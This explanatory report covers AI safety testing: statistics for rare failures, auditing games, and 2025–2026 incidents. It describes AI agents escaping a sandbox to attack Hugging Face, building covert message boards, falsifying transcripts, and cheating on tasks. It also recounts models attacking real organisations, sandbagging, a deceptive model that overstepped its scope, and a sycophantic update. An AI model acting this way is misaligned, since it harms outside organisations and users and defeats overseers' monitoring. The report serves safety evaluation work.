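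These rates don't predict real behaviour, because the scenarios start after several failures, when a model has most reason to look for another way in, and repeat the same 100 situations up to five times. Another weakness is that Opus 5 both played the auditor and classified the results, including its own. The institute didn't report how the ranking would change with a judge from another company.

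Evaluation awareness affects the newest models most. In 89% of runs, Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently with real targets, although its attacks still broke the rules of the simulated task. Later Claude models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, so their low rates of misbehaviour may not mean they are safer. The institute nevertheless recommends treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are fake. The July incident supports this recommendation, because Mythos 5 said that a real person was fake. In 0.76% of its real internal traffic, OpenAI has also found models stating that they were in a simulation.

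### What the institute changed

In August, AISI committed itself to four changes:

- Staff must justify internet access for each test, with fine-grained limits on what agents can reach. The institute already used such limits in its other tests.
- Monitoring will follow a test as it runs and flag or block out-of-scope actions.
- Test designers will assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and will limit in advance what it could do.
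- Extra checks will confirm that a task is correctly specified and that agents can solve it by the intended route.

On 1 October, the AI Security Institute published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that the institute had also decided to run future tests without internet access, a step beyond the controls it announced in August. The Zero Energy tests in November were offline.

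Running the tests offline protects the public but makes them less realistic in two ways. First, real attackers can download tools and look things up, so an offline test may underestimate what a model could do for them. On Zero Energy, the Astra models built or repaired some of their own tools, which an attacker with an internet connection might not need to do. Second, the institute can no longer see how an agent treats real outsiders. It has to imitate them, which can give a model more clues that it is being tested. Astra's 89% shows that this problem is already large.

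Losing that realism is justified because the people on GitHub had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and the institute had no right to accept the risk for them. Allowing access only to approved websites, as in CAISI's cyber tests, could recover some of the realism. Better imitations of the internet would also help, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they are working on more realistic simulations.

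The institute also announced an independent review by METR. In August they were still agreeing its scope, and on 23 October the institute said it was giving METR the transcripts and the access it needed. Almost three months after the incident, the review had therefore not yet produced findings, and the published explanations still came from the organisation that ran the test and the company that built the model.

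## Estimating what the tests missed

In UK AISI's July test, five of the seven models did nothing unsanctioned in their combined 44 runs. That is weak evidence of what they would do in 44,000 runs. Testers can't list the faults they missed, but they can estimate how common or numerous those faults might be from the number of runs, the overlap between two teams' findings, or the share of deliberately planted faults that an audit catches.

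### Counting runs

If a model fails in a proportion *p* of its runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose a coding agent deletes the wrong folder in one task out of 10,000. Testers who watch it do 1,000 tasks have about a 9.5% chance of seeing this happen. If customers then give it ten million tasks, it will delete the wrong folder about 1,000 times.

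| True failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 100 runs | In 1,000 runs | In 10,000 runs | Expected failures in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10 |

Testers who see no failures can still put an upper bound on the failure rate. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate *p* at which *n* runs would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Unless *n* is small, *p* is close to 3/*n*. A thousand clean runs therefore give an upper bound of 0.3%, or 30,000 failures in ten million uses. The coding agent fails at one-thirtieth of that rate and still deletes a thousand folders in ten million uses.

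The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task usually are not. In the test that UK AISI built from the July incident, GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 500 runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the rate of that behaviour. But those runs consisted of only 100 scenarios, each run five times. If the scenario largely determines what the model does, the test is closer to 100 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 3%.

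*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reran coding agents' solutions under restrictions, and none lost its original verdict. For one group of solutions, the upper bound on the rate of lost verdicts was 4.95% if each solution was an independent trial. If only the 25 tasks were independent, the upper bound on the share of tasks affected was 11.29%.

Developers' published results of zero are often hard to use because developers count trials differently. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks and made 30 attempts at each, while Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on difficulty. A reader can't put these numbers into the same formula, and a reported 0% with no count can't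 be used to bound the true rate.

If the scorer catches only half of the failures, the upper bound doubles, so 1,000 apparently clean runs rule out only failure rates above 0.6%. Williams and colleagues make a similar distinction for deployment simulation, between simulating enough conversations and having an audit sensitive enough to find misbehaviour in them. The runs also have to resemble real use, and if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, adding more runs of that test won't help.

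Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean test result should change an estimate of a model's rate of harmful answers. The calculation compares a worrying rate with half that rate, given that 520 prompts produce no harmful answers. If the worrying rate is 1%, the clean result lowers its odds against the half rate by a factor of about 14. If the worrying rate is 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3. So a test that gives strong evidence about a common failure can be nearly worthless for a rare one. Even one harmful answer in 520 would favour a rate of 0.5% over 1%, because a 1% rate should produce about five.

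### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Anthropic researchers have tried to forecast failures that never appear in a test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that got a harmless answer in testing may have a small chance of getting a harmful one. They call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*. Their method has four steps:

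1. Measure the elicitation probability of every query in a small test set. For a specific harmful sentence, researchers can calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each successive piece of text, without waiting for the model to write the sentence.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. Convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line, log(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*, where one query in *n* scores above ψ.
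4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use.

On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a chance of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. Testers who took one answer to each of the original 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

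Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the numbers of queries they tried, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest query were that accurate. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been far off. Only 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a company to release a model it should have held back.

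The researchers also varied the standing instructions given to a model and forecast how likely it was to choose multiple-choice answers that involved seeking power, preserving itself or copying itself elsewhere. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, but a model may act differently as an agent than it does when choosing between two written options.

The method has been tested only on samples up to about a thousand times larger than the test set, while popular models receive billions of queries. It also assumes the test queries come from the same population as the real ones. For unexpected behaviour, the more serious limit is that somebody has to name the behaviour before anyone can measure its probability.

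#### Later methods

Measuring elicitation probabilities can be expensive when many different answers would count as harmful. Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a cheaper way, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes one version. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity, collect harmful outputs from it, and then correct for how much less likely the original model is to write each one:

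estimated rate = (1/*n*) × the sum, over harmful outputs *x*, of P(original writes *x*) / P(unsafe version writes *x*)

Suppose the unsafe version produces 100 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts, and the original is 100,000 times less likely to produce each of them. The original's estimated rate of harmful outputs is then one in a million. Testers sampling from the original would need about three million attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful output.

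This works only if the unsafe version fails in the ways the original would. If the original can also reach a harmful answer by a route the unsafe version rarely takes, the estimate will usually be too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses the same principle and points out that the search may also reveal concrete ways the model can reach the failure. That could make the method useful for repairs as well as estimates. An institute that can only send queries to a model can't alter its internal activity, so it would need more access or the developer's help.

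OpenAI's deployment simulation instead samples realistic conversations without making failures more common. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, OpenAI fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at real usage data. AlgeriaTech reports that the method can't reliably identify behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure just below that limit would happen almost 50 times in ten million messages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also criticises the method as unreliable for rare behaviour, but gives no figure.

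Simulation and importance sampling are therefore not much help with a failure that is both rare and new. Simulation can find a new kind of failure if it is fairly common, and importance sampling can measure a very rare one if somebody has already described it.

### Comparing what two teams found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and later catching a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates how much of the population they caught the first time. Software inspectors apply the same reasoning to faults that two reviewers find separately. If the teams find *A* and *B* faults, and *C* appear on both lists, then

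estimated total = *A* × *B* / *C*

Suppose a developer finds 20 faults in a model, a government team finds 15, and 10 are the same. The government team found half of the developer's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams have found 25 different faults, so an estimated 5 remain undiscovered. Because these counts are small, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to about 36, even if the method's assumptions hold.

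The calculation assumes that the faults one team finds are no more likely than the rest to be found by the other team. This is rarely true, because some faults are easy for everyone to find. Suppose the model has 10 easy faults, which both teams always find, and 100 hard ones, of which the developer finds 10 and the government team 5. If each team finds hard faults at random, they will most likely have none of those in common. The developer's list then has 20 faults and the government team's has 15, with 10 on both, exactly as before. The formula again gives a total of 30, although the model has 110 faults and the teams have missed 85 of them.

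Sharing tools, scenarios or early findings also increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Dividing the work reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. If the developer concentrates on flattery and the institute on cyber ranges, they might both find only two of the same faults, and the formula would give an estimate of 150 even if few faults were left to find. The teams also have to agree on what counts as one fault, since a developer might list three jailbreaks separately while the institute treats them as a single design weakness.

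The estimate is most useful as a warning. If two teams search the same area with different methods and find few of the same faults, that is good evidence that many remain to be found. A large overlap is only weak evidence that few remain, because both teams may have found the same easy faults.

No developer or institute appears to have published such an overlap for an AI model, and readers can't work one out from the public accounts. OpenAI described UK AISI's 2025 reports of faults in OpenAI's biological safeguards, but didn't say how many of those faults its own staff had already found. A developer or institute could publish the three numbers without revealing how to attack the model.

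### Failures seen only once

A single team can make a related estimate by looking at how often each kind of failure recurs. If most kinds have appeared many times, there are probably few common ones left to discover. If many have appeared exactly once, others of similar rarity have probably not appeared at all. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, puts this into a formula:

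chance that the next session shows a new kind of failure ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of sessions

If testers run 1,000 sessions and see 12 kinds of failure exactly once each, the next session has about a 1.2% chance of producing a new kind of failure. Testers don't have to list the possible failures beforehand, so this estimate suits unexpected behaviour better than a bound on how often a named failure occurs.

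Testers who check the estimated chance of a new kind of failure after every session, and stop the first time it looks low enough, will often stop because of a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that remains valid however often testers check. It works like a series of bets that this chance is below a chosen limit. Each session without a new kind of failure increases the money held, and each new kind reduces it. Testers can stop with 95% confidence once the money reaches 20 times the original stake. New kinds of failure are frequent early in testing, so the method spreads the stake over bets that start at different times.

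Li and colleagues tested their method on about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, in which a language model had identified 538 kinds of failure. Across repeated draws from this collection, they needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that fewer than one session in ten would show a new kind. That is more than six times the 475 runs per model in UK AISI's cheating study, even though one in ten is a fairly loose limit. They would have needed fewer sessions with a coarser list of failures, since many of the 538 kinds were presumably variations on ordinary coding mistakes.

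Checking every session is also expensive. Li and colleagues cut the number of trusted labels they needed from 3,045 to 896 by using a cheap automatic labeller and checking only some of its answers, but they had to examine 8,943 sessions.

The estimate holds only for the kind of use the testers sampled. Li and colleagues can correct for a difference between testing and real use if testers know how large it is, but testers usually won't know this for a new model used in new ways. A company also can't tell from a 1% chance of a new failure whether the failure will be a badly named file or a leaked password.

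### Planting known faults

Software engineers sometimes plant bugs in a program and count how many the reviewers find. If reviewers find *k* of *K* planted bugs and also find *n* real ones, then

estimated number of real bugs = *n* × *K* / *k*

If an audit catches 7 of 10 planted faults and finds 21 real ones, the estimated total is 30 real faults, 9 of which were missed. This estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. If auditors catch only 35% of real faults, the total is 60, and they have missed 39.

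AI researchers have so far used only the first half of this method. In auditing games, they plant a fault in a separate copy of a model, ask auditors to find it, and report how often the auditors succeed.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. But people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce.

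Anthropic therefore built AI agents to do the auditing, which it described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025). An investigator agent looked for the same hidden objective. It tended to fix on its first ideas, so the researchers also ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings. A separate red-teaming agent held hundreds of conversations at once to look for any concerning behaviour in models where researchers had planted ten. People then had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

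UK AISI's game dealt with sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues divided researchers into two teams of three or four. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests, and gave some of the three honest models odd but harmless habits. The blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internals. It then had another 80 person-hours, when it could also train the models.

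In January 2026, Anthropic tested its own pre-release audit, as described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The team trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. They mixed these with two benign models and ran a shortened version of the audit. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and the researcher who normally reviews the results had two hours to judge all five models.

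*AuditBench* (February 2026) is the broadest of these tests. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring one country's interests or inventing citations. An automated investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. Sheshadri and colleagues counted a success if any guess was right.

| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
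| Hidden objective, human teams (2025) | Find one objective | 3 of 4 teams |
| Hidden objective, Anthropic's investigator agent (2025) | Find the same objective | 13% of attempts; 42% with combined findings |
| Anthropic's red-teaming agent (2025) | Find ten planted behaviours | 7 of 10 |
| UK AISI's sandbagging game (2025) | Classify five models | 1 of 5 correct; 2 of 5 once training was allowed |
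| Anthropic's saboteur test (2026) | Classify five models | 5 of 5 with a human reader; the agent alone exposed 1 of 3 saboteurs |
| *AuditBench* (2026) | Find the behaviour in each of 56 models | 22.3% to 58.0%, depending on the tools |

Several of these samples are tiny. An auditor who catches three saboteurs out of three could have a true detection rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence.

#### False alarms

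The results also depend on whether auditors are penalised for false alarms. In its first attempt, the UK blue team correctly flagged one of the two sandbagging models, but it also flagged all three that were not sandbagging. Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, so its success rates don't measure how often the same investigator would wrongly flag a model without one.

In Kaur's analysis, a test is informative to the extent that it gives different results for safe and unsafe models. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign is then as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts that produce no harmful response, if testers are using the prompts to decide between harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If the campaign instead succeeded against 90% of both, a failure would not help testers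 tell which kind of model they have. Readers cannot tell these cases apart when developers publish only the success rate of their attacks. Auditing games can measure how often attacks succeed against safe models, provided they include enough of those models.

### Which access made detection possible

Anthropic found that its agents could find the hidden objective only with tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data. Government testers rarely have either kind of tool.

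In the UK game, permission to train the models helped most. After training on one correct answer to a test question, every sandbagging model showed its full ability. Some honest models also improved, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Removing it may be enough for a capability test, because testers mainly need to know what the model can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this training in the short term. An institute could also ask for permission to train the model itself, or ask the developer for a trained copy. Training on other kinds of task didn't work, so testers would need examples from the actual test.

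Access to the models' internals had mixed results. The UK team's probes, which look for patterns associated with deception, correctly flagged one sandbagging model but also raised false alarms. In *AuditBench*, tools for examining internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it slightly on the groups with stronger training against confessing. The best tools used a second model to write many varied prompts, some in formats that an ordinary chat window doesn't allow, and collected the answers without examining the models' internals. The most effective of these tools raised the overall success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. An institute could use them without access to the model's weights if the developer's interface accepted such prompts.

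Part of the difference between Anthropic's two findings may come from the investigators. Sheshadri and colleagues used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator and found that it often failed to use good evidence. In one case, a tool pointed to competitive programming problems, which were directly related to the hidden behaviour, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. A better investigator might find more with the same access.

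When the investigator received summaries from the auditing tool Petri, its success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. In runs where it read the summaries, it questioned the models about a third as often as it did without Petri, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri's standard scenarios concentrate on dramatic opportunities for sabotage, but few of the planted behaviours involved sabotage. The summaries helped with some behaviours, such as a tendency to agree with mistaken users, which the investigator recognised in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it became much worse at noticing a model that withheld information out of concern for animals. An institute would probably do better to run both kinds of audit separately and combine the results.

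In Anthropic's saboteur test, a researcher caught two of the three saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The agent's summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but its overall report left out the evidence against these two, and their average scores looked no worse than those of the benign models. Testers who see only a developer's averages could therefore miss a saboteur even when the developer's records contain evidence of the sabotage.

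### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

A detection rate for planted faults is useful only if it also holds for faults that arise in ordinary training. Planted faults are probably easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that planting a fault through narrow training changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internals, while a fault that develops over a whole training process may be more diffuse. Planted faults also have short descriptions that an auditor can guess correctly, whereas a real fault may be a loose collection of tendencies that people would describe differently.

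Planted faults can also be harder to find than accidental ones, because someone may have designed them to escape detection. The red team in the UK game was trying to defeat the auditors, as a malicious developer might. Its sandbagging models didn't need to reason about underperforming, so auditors couldn't catch them by reading a chain of thought, although that might expose a model that decided for itself to sandbag. But Taylor and colleagues warn that their positive result could be too optimistic, because training might not bring out the full ability of a model that underperforms for reasons of its own.

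*AuditBench* provides the best evidence of how much the planting method matters. The same 14 behaviours were much easier to find in some models than in others, depending only on how the researchers had trained the models. The average success rate across the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest. If an audit found 21 real faults, those rates would imply totals of about 41 and 95. Nobody knows which group is more like a frontier model, so any single estimate of a frontier model's undetected faults would be mostly guesswork.

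The saboteur test had one flaw that made detection easier and another that made it harder. The saboteurs did not systematically try to hide, so they were easier to catch than careful ones would be. But even the two benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs somewhat harder to pick out. If the benign models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5, the automated scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs. Treutlein and colleagues reasonably claim only that the audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company.

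Auditing agents have found behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found several of the unusual tendencies in the Claude 4 system card, including the models' drift into what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state. These results show that the agent can detect real faults, but they aren't enough to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many others it missed.

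Developers could get closer to a real detection rate by auditing old models. They have saved snapshots of models in which users later found faults, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users. A team that doesn't know a model's history could audit it with today's methods, and the developer could count how many of the known faults the team found. OpenAI did something similar for one fault, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking. Human auditors may remember the famous cases, and automated auditors may have been trained on text about them, so the developer would need to include faults it never made public. Even then, the test would cover only faults that somebody eventually noticed.

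## What was caught before release and what was not

Between 2025 and December 2026, tests for unexpected behaviour clearly stopped the release of a frontier model in only one publicly known case. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of what its own tests found. Most of the other serious failures happened while companies were still training, testing or internally using the models, so the models affected outsiders before any test of a finished product could have caught the problem.

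The main cases with published dates are these:

| What happened | When | Who noticed first | Discovery and disclosure | Was a test looking for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update flattered users | April 2025 | OpenAI, partly from users' feedback | Clear within about two days; explained within about a week | No |
| Claude models broke into three organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic, in old transcripts | Found on 24 July, disclosed on 30 July | No, the tests measured hacking skill |
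| Gemini broke into three companies | May 2026 | Unclear | Disclosed on 18 September | No, the test measured hacking skill |
| OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | Unclear | Reported almost three months later | Unclear |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | July 2026, after signs from May | Hugging Face | Disclosed on 16 July; traced to OpenAI on 20 July | No, the test measured hacking skill |
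| Agents in a UK AISI test acted against outsiders | 25–28 July 2026 | UK AISI, through a network alert | Found on 28 July, disclosed on 4 August | No, the test measured hacking skill |
| Meta's Muse broke into a company | Unclear | Unclear | Disclosed on 5 August 2026 | No, the test measured hacking skill |
| GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its actions and exceeded its scope | By September 2026 | OpenAI, in its own tests | Announced on 28 September | Yes |

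### A release stopped by the developer's own tests

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests, it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to do work it didn't have permission for, without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and reporting its work to the user.

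The problem was closely tied to an improvement. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. An agent that pushes through obstacles is more useful, but some obstacles are limits set on purpose. Jain said the right balance is still hard to find, and OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the regression.

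OpenAI was well placed to catch these two behaviours because it had already tested the previous Astra for deception and for obeying restrictions, so it had results to compare. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the new model did worse than the old one in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's account did not identify. Without names or scores, outsiders can't tell how large the regression was or hold another company's model to the same standard. The case is good evidence that testing can show when a known behaviour has become more common, but much weaker evidence that the same tests would catch a new kind of behaviour.

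Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI also had some reason to publicise the decision, which Beaumont notes came a day before AI executives were due to meet Trump, at a time of pressure on companies to be more accountable. But it also came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where a new model would have been useful. OpenAI published the system card for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later.

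Anthropic has also delayed models, for different reasons. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it held Mythos back for four months. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic postponed some later launches because its safeguards weren't strong enough to prevent misuse. These delays show that a developer will sometimes give up revenue for safety. But they concerned what people might do with the models, and Anthropic has not linked them to anything unexpected that a model did, so they don't count as catches of unexpected behaviour.

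### No public delay because of a government finding

There appears to be no public case of a company delaying or withholding a model because of a government tester's findings. In the closest cases, the findings led to fixes instead. In 2025, UK AISI's reports led OpenAI to strengthen its biological safeguards around two launches, both of which went ahead, and CAISI's findings led it to fix ChatGPT Agent after release.

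Government testers may have influenced other releases privately, since a company that fixes a fault before launch has little reason to say who found it. The American centre has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), so its publications can't currently reveal such cases. UK AISI does publish, but it can't find faults in a model it doesn't receive. ITPro counted two times within a month in 2026 when Anthropic declined to submit a new model to the institute.

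It is also possible that governments have found nothing serious enough to stop a launch. Neither institute can block a release under a voluntary agreement, so even a worrying finding delays a launch only if the company agrees. For example, UK AISI published its unfavourable simulations of GPT-6 Astra several weeks after the model's release, and it is unclear whether OpenAI had the results in time to act on them.

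### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, too eager to please users. It flattered them, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

- *Automated tests.* The model generally did well on fixed sets of questions, including those that tested its behaviour.
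- *A trial with users.* OpenAI gave the update to a small number of people and compared their reactions with those to the existing version. They seemed to like it.
- *Safety tests.* These mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and false statements, but largely to track progress and not to decide whether to launch.
- *Expert testers.* Some staff who spent time talking to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged flattery, and some testers were more concerned about its tone and style.

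OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, but its launch process had no test for it. Experienced staff felt vaguely uneasy about the model, but managers went ahead with the launch because other test results were good. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

The users' approval was poor evidence of whether the model had this fault. OpenAI thinks one contributing cause was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Its trial with users relied partly on the same ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in it.

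Several other changes, including better use of a user's past conversations, may also have contributed, though each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes they together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery, so testing each change separately could not have shown whether the combination was safe.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, users' feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The response was quick, but ChatGPT has so many users that a very large number could have used the faulty version over those few days. OpenAI acknowledged that more users were asking for deeply personal advice than a year earlier.

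Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It added tests for flattery, planned trials with volunteers who would give direct feedback, and said it would announce even subtle updates. It had expected this update to be minor and had not announced it in advance. Joint testing concentrates on major new models, so an outside tester is unlikely to have caught the fault.

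The most similar later case is GPT-5.1's unpredicted use of its web browser as a calculator. This was far less harmful than the flattery, but both faults arose in ordinary use, without an attacker.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident began during the training of models not intended for customers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, the benchmark of software vulnerabilities, escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents based on Sol also took part.

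OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier:

1. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a message for other agents in a shared software service. It was supposed to be working alone.
2. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
3. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity connected to the board. Staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
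4. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents knocked out the shared service. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day, rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests.
5. On 8 July, agents set up a new message board. By 11 July they were attacking Hugging Face.
6. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to the agents. It connected them to the attack the next day, 69 days after the first message.

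Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company disclosed on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, without knowing whose it was. Five days later, OpenAI said the attack came from its own agents. By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also broken into part of OpenAI's own infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets there.

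The investigation on 5 July was the best chance to prevent this. OpenAI says that the people leading it did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. They repaired the weaknesses they could see, which cleared the board as a side effect, and then gave the same kind of agent the same kind of task. The repairs did not stop the agents from looking for other weaknesses, and they found new ones within days.

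OpenAI had systems that checked models' chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitors knowing what happened in this incident. An alert also isn't enough by itself, as the one on 27 June showed. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alerts are false.

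#### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at the company and had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

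Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board had never been solved by any of its models. The agents had worked out the answers by cheating but wrongly believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check transcripts, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

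Some agents also learned to falsify their own transcripts by making it look as though they had run a different command. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This is a problem for testers who rely on transcripts, because the falsified part may be what they need to see. Independent records, such as network logs, would be harder for an agent to alter, at least if it can't access them.

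METR's investigators had so much text to analyse that they left much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where its report notes otherwise. METR's investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's handling of the investigation, so the account of the missed warnings in May and June rests mainly on OpenAI's word, although OpenAI had little reason to invent them.

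### Incidents found in old records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company started reviewing transcripts on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for roughly three months.

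The review covered 141,006 runs, six of which involved attacks on real organisations. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Searching specifically for internet access was far more efficient, but Anthropic had no obvious reason to do that until another company reported a similar failure.

The tests took place in an environment run by Irregular, the security company. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models had internet access while their instructions said they did not. Each of the three models involved reacted differently:

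- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company in four runs and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data. It eventually recognised in every run that the system was real, and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It considered that this might be the real internet, then talked itself out of the idea.
- An internal research model compromised another company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

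Two of the three organisations told Anthropic they had not detected the activity. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. Without the review, these intrusions might never have become public.

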